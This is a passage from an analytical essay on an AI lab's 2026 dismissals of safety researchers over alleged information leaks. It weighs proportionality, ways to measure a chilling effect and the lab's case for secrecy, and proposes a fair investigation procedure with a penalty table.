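| Was it part of the job? | By his account, common practice | Contact with METR was | Contact with other organisations was | The email access was, for recruiting | No |
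| What harm could the content do? | Little, if he describes it correctly | Unknown | Unknown; he says he removed sensitive details | Unknown | Unknown; Google says it included private data |
| Was the recipient under contract? | Unknown | Unknown for the messages at issue | Unknown | No recipient in the reason she was given | Unknown |
| Did the employee get written reasons? | Unknown | No, by his account | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
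| Who investigated? | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Google |
| Was there an appeal? | None that he describes | None that he describes | None that he describes | None that she describes | Unknown |
| Would the law protect it? | Possibly the memo to the board, if it reported lawbreaking; not the document | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not; opening an email isn't a report | Her complaint about discrimination, yes; copying the files, unclear |

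Whether dismissal was proportionate depends most on how much harm the messages did, which is what outsiders know least about. The public evidence is consistent with one of the 2026 researchers having sent Greenblatt a working description of how OpenAI trains Astra, in which case most people would understand a dismissal even if the motive was good. It is also consistent with the messages containing nothing beyond what METR and Redwood had already seen in the records OpenAI gave them, which would make dismissal look very harsh.

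Each of the 2026 dismissals could be legal and still unfair, because a California employer can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason.

OpenAI also shouldn't have treated the three as one case. By their own accounts, they did different things for different reasons, and Wang's alleged offence had no connection with METR or Greenblatt. The evidence may be stronger against some of them than others, but a single announcement that all three broke the rules on sensitive information makes it impossible to tell.

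### Is there a chilling effect?

Korbak et al. write that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. On X, Wang warned staff that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why."

This is plausible, because people usually become more careful after a colleague loses a job for something they do themselves. But nobody has published a measurement of the effect, and the three have an interest in the claim. OpenAI's safety staff were also complaining before the dismissals. Fortune reported that Daniel Kokotajlo used the phrase "chilling effect" in 2024 about attempts to publish research on risk. Some of the fear in October 2026 may therefore predate the dismissals. However, 394 OpenAI employees signed a public petition on pacing AI development in the summer of 2026, which suggests that many were comfortable disagreeing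 openly then.

Counting safety reports before and after the dismissals is the obvious test, but reports are rare. Suppose a lab receives $a$ reports in the months before a dismissal and $b$ in an equal period afterwards. If reports arrive independently, the size of the change relative to chance is roughly

$$z = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}}$$

and a value of about 2 is reasonable evidence of a real change. If reports fell from four a month to two, it would take six months on each side to reach that value, since $(24-12)/\sqrt{36} = 2$. By then other things would have changed too. Drafts sent to outside readers are much more common. If these fell from 40 a month to 20, a single month on each side would give $20/\sqrt{60}$, or about 2.6. A lab that logs requests for clearance would therefore see a chill in that log long before it saw one in its hotline figures.

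A fall in drafts wouldn't prove that staff were afraid. They might be busy with a release, or have started following a sensible rule they used to ignore. It would help to compare the safety team with other teams, and one lab with another over the same months.

An anonymous survey could ask about fear directly, but frightened staff may not believe that it is anonymous. Social scientists get around this with a list experiment. Half the staff see four harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half do the same with a list that adds "I have kept a safety concern to myself because I feared for my job." The difference between the two averages estimates the share of staff who have done this, without anyone revealing their own answer. In a lab with 3,000 staff, the estimate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points, assuming that everyone answers and that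 the answers have a standard deviation of about one, but in a safety team of 100 it would be nearly useless.

Outside evaluators could also collect evidence on how employees respond to interview requests. METR interviewed about 15 employees at Anthropic. An evaluator doing similar interviews inside OpenAI could record how many people it asks, how many decline, and how many want a manager or lawyer present. It could publish those numbers without revealing anything about a model.

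### The case for speed and silence

A lab that suspects a leak has good reasons to act quickly. An employee who learns of an investigation can delete messages, copy more files or call a new employer. Google gave Linwei Ding the benefit of the doubt after one video call, but by then he had already taken thousands of pages. An employee can send a secret method in one message, so even a day of continued access may be too long.

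The lab also has reasons to say little publicly about a dismissal. Describing exactly what leaked might repeat the secret or confirm a rumour to rivals. An employer that publicly accuses a named person of misconduct can face a defamation suit, and anything it says can come up in a later trial. The employee may also want privacy. Most companies therefore confirm only that someone has left.

OpenAI wrote that it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust," ABC News reported. A team that believes a colleague has passed on its secrets will stop sharing information with that colleague, so waiting months for an outside investigator could damage the team even if the investigator eventually clears the person.

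These arguments strongly support cutting off access immediately and keeping technical details secret, but only weakly support dismissing someone the same day or refusing to tell them why. A suspended employee with no laptop or badge can't take anything more from the company's systems, and the lab can copy the relevant logs before it tells them about the investigation. The employee also already knows whatever they are supposed to have leaked, so a private written explanation reveals nothing new.

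OpenAI didn't follow its own argument for silence either. It said publicly that there had been a pattern of misconduct and a breach of trust worse than the researchers had admitted, but gave no facts anyone could check. This harmed three people's reputations more than silence would have, and did little to convince those who already doubted the company. The researchers could test the privacy argument by giving OpenAI written permission to publish its reasons. OpenAI would then have to justify its silence by citing trade secrets or legal risk.

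### A fair procedure

A lab should first suspend the employee's access to the systems concerned, keep the employee on full pay, and preserve the logs. Within two working days, it should give the employee a written statement identifying the document or message at issue, the rule it may have broken, and the date the lab first learned of it. The employee keeps a copy that describes any real secrets in general terms, and can read the full version under supervision at the office. This is roughly what a defence contractor's employee gets when the government proposes to revoke their security clearance.

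The investigator should come from outside the company and report to a board committee, not management. A law firm that regularly defends the lab in court isn't independent enough. The investigator will need a technical adviser to judge how much a rival could learn from the material, ideally someone who works in safety evaluation, has signed a confidentiality agreement and has no connection with the employee. Such a person may be hard to find in a small field, so the lab should agree on a few names in advance.

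The investigator should examine the suspected disclosure and should not ask about the employee's loyalty, opinions on AI risk or behaviour during a boardroom dispute. Searches should cover the relevant dates and recipients, and the lab should look at a personal phone only with the employee's written consent or a court order. If investigators find an unrelated breach, they should check how the lab treated other people who did the same thing before using it against the employee.

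The employee should have ten working days to reply, with a lawyer or colleague present at any interview, and should be able to name witnesses. The investigator then writes findings on the facts, and someone who took no part in the investigation decides on the penalty. An appeal should go to a different member of the board committee or an outside arbitrator. The process could take about six weeks, which is slow for an AI company but much faster than a lawsuit.

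Penalties should depend on harm, intent and honesty:

| What the investigator finds | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The employee made a legally protected report | No penalty |
| A harmless document went out without permission | A reminder of the rule |
| Restricted material went to someone under contract, in good faith | A written warning |
| A careless disclosure or accidental access, promptly reported | Training, and narrower access for a time |
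| The employee knowingly ignored a clear rule, in good faith, and the material could help a rival or an attacker | Loss of sensitive access; dismissal if the harm is serious or it happens again |
| The employee lied to the investigator or destroyed evidence after learning of the inquiry | Usually dismissal |
| The employee took secrets for money, a competitor or a foreign government | Dismissal and a report to law enforcement |

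The fifth row will cause the most argument. A lab might say that anyone who deliberately ignores a clear rule must be dismissed, because otherwise each researcher will decide which secrets to keep. That is fair if the lab has a clear rule, a quick way to get permission and a record of applying both to everyone. Without those, dismissal for a first offence mostly punishes people for guessing wrong.

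When the case ends, the investigator should send the full findings under seal to the board's safety committee. If the employee had criticised the lab's safety work, the investigator should also send a copy to a regulator that can keep it confidential, such as the state attorney general. The sealed findings should state what the employee had criticised, who knew about the criticism, and how the lab treated comparable breaches. The public statement could be two or three sentences long: "An outside investigator found that an employee sent one restricted document to one person without permission. It contained no weights or training methods. The investigator found no link to the employee's earlier safety complaints." Rivals could not use this statement, and publishing a false one would be risky while a regulator held the full findings.

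OpenAI could still do this for the 2026 dismissals. Its Safety and Security Committee has the researchers' letter and could hire an investigator, though any board member who discussed Balesni's work with him would be a witness and would have to step aside. Much of the dispute looks checkable. IT's records should show whether Wang asked to lose her access and how soon after opening the email she reported it. The executives Balesni says he consulted can confirm or deny it. METR has its own record of the correspondence with Korbak. The Signal chats are harder to check because some messages may no longer exist, but the investigator can interview Greenblatt and compare what he knew with what OpenAI had already shown him in August.
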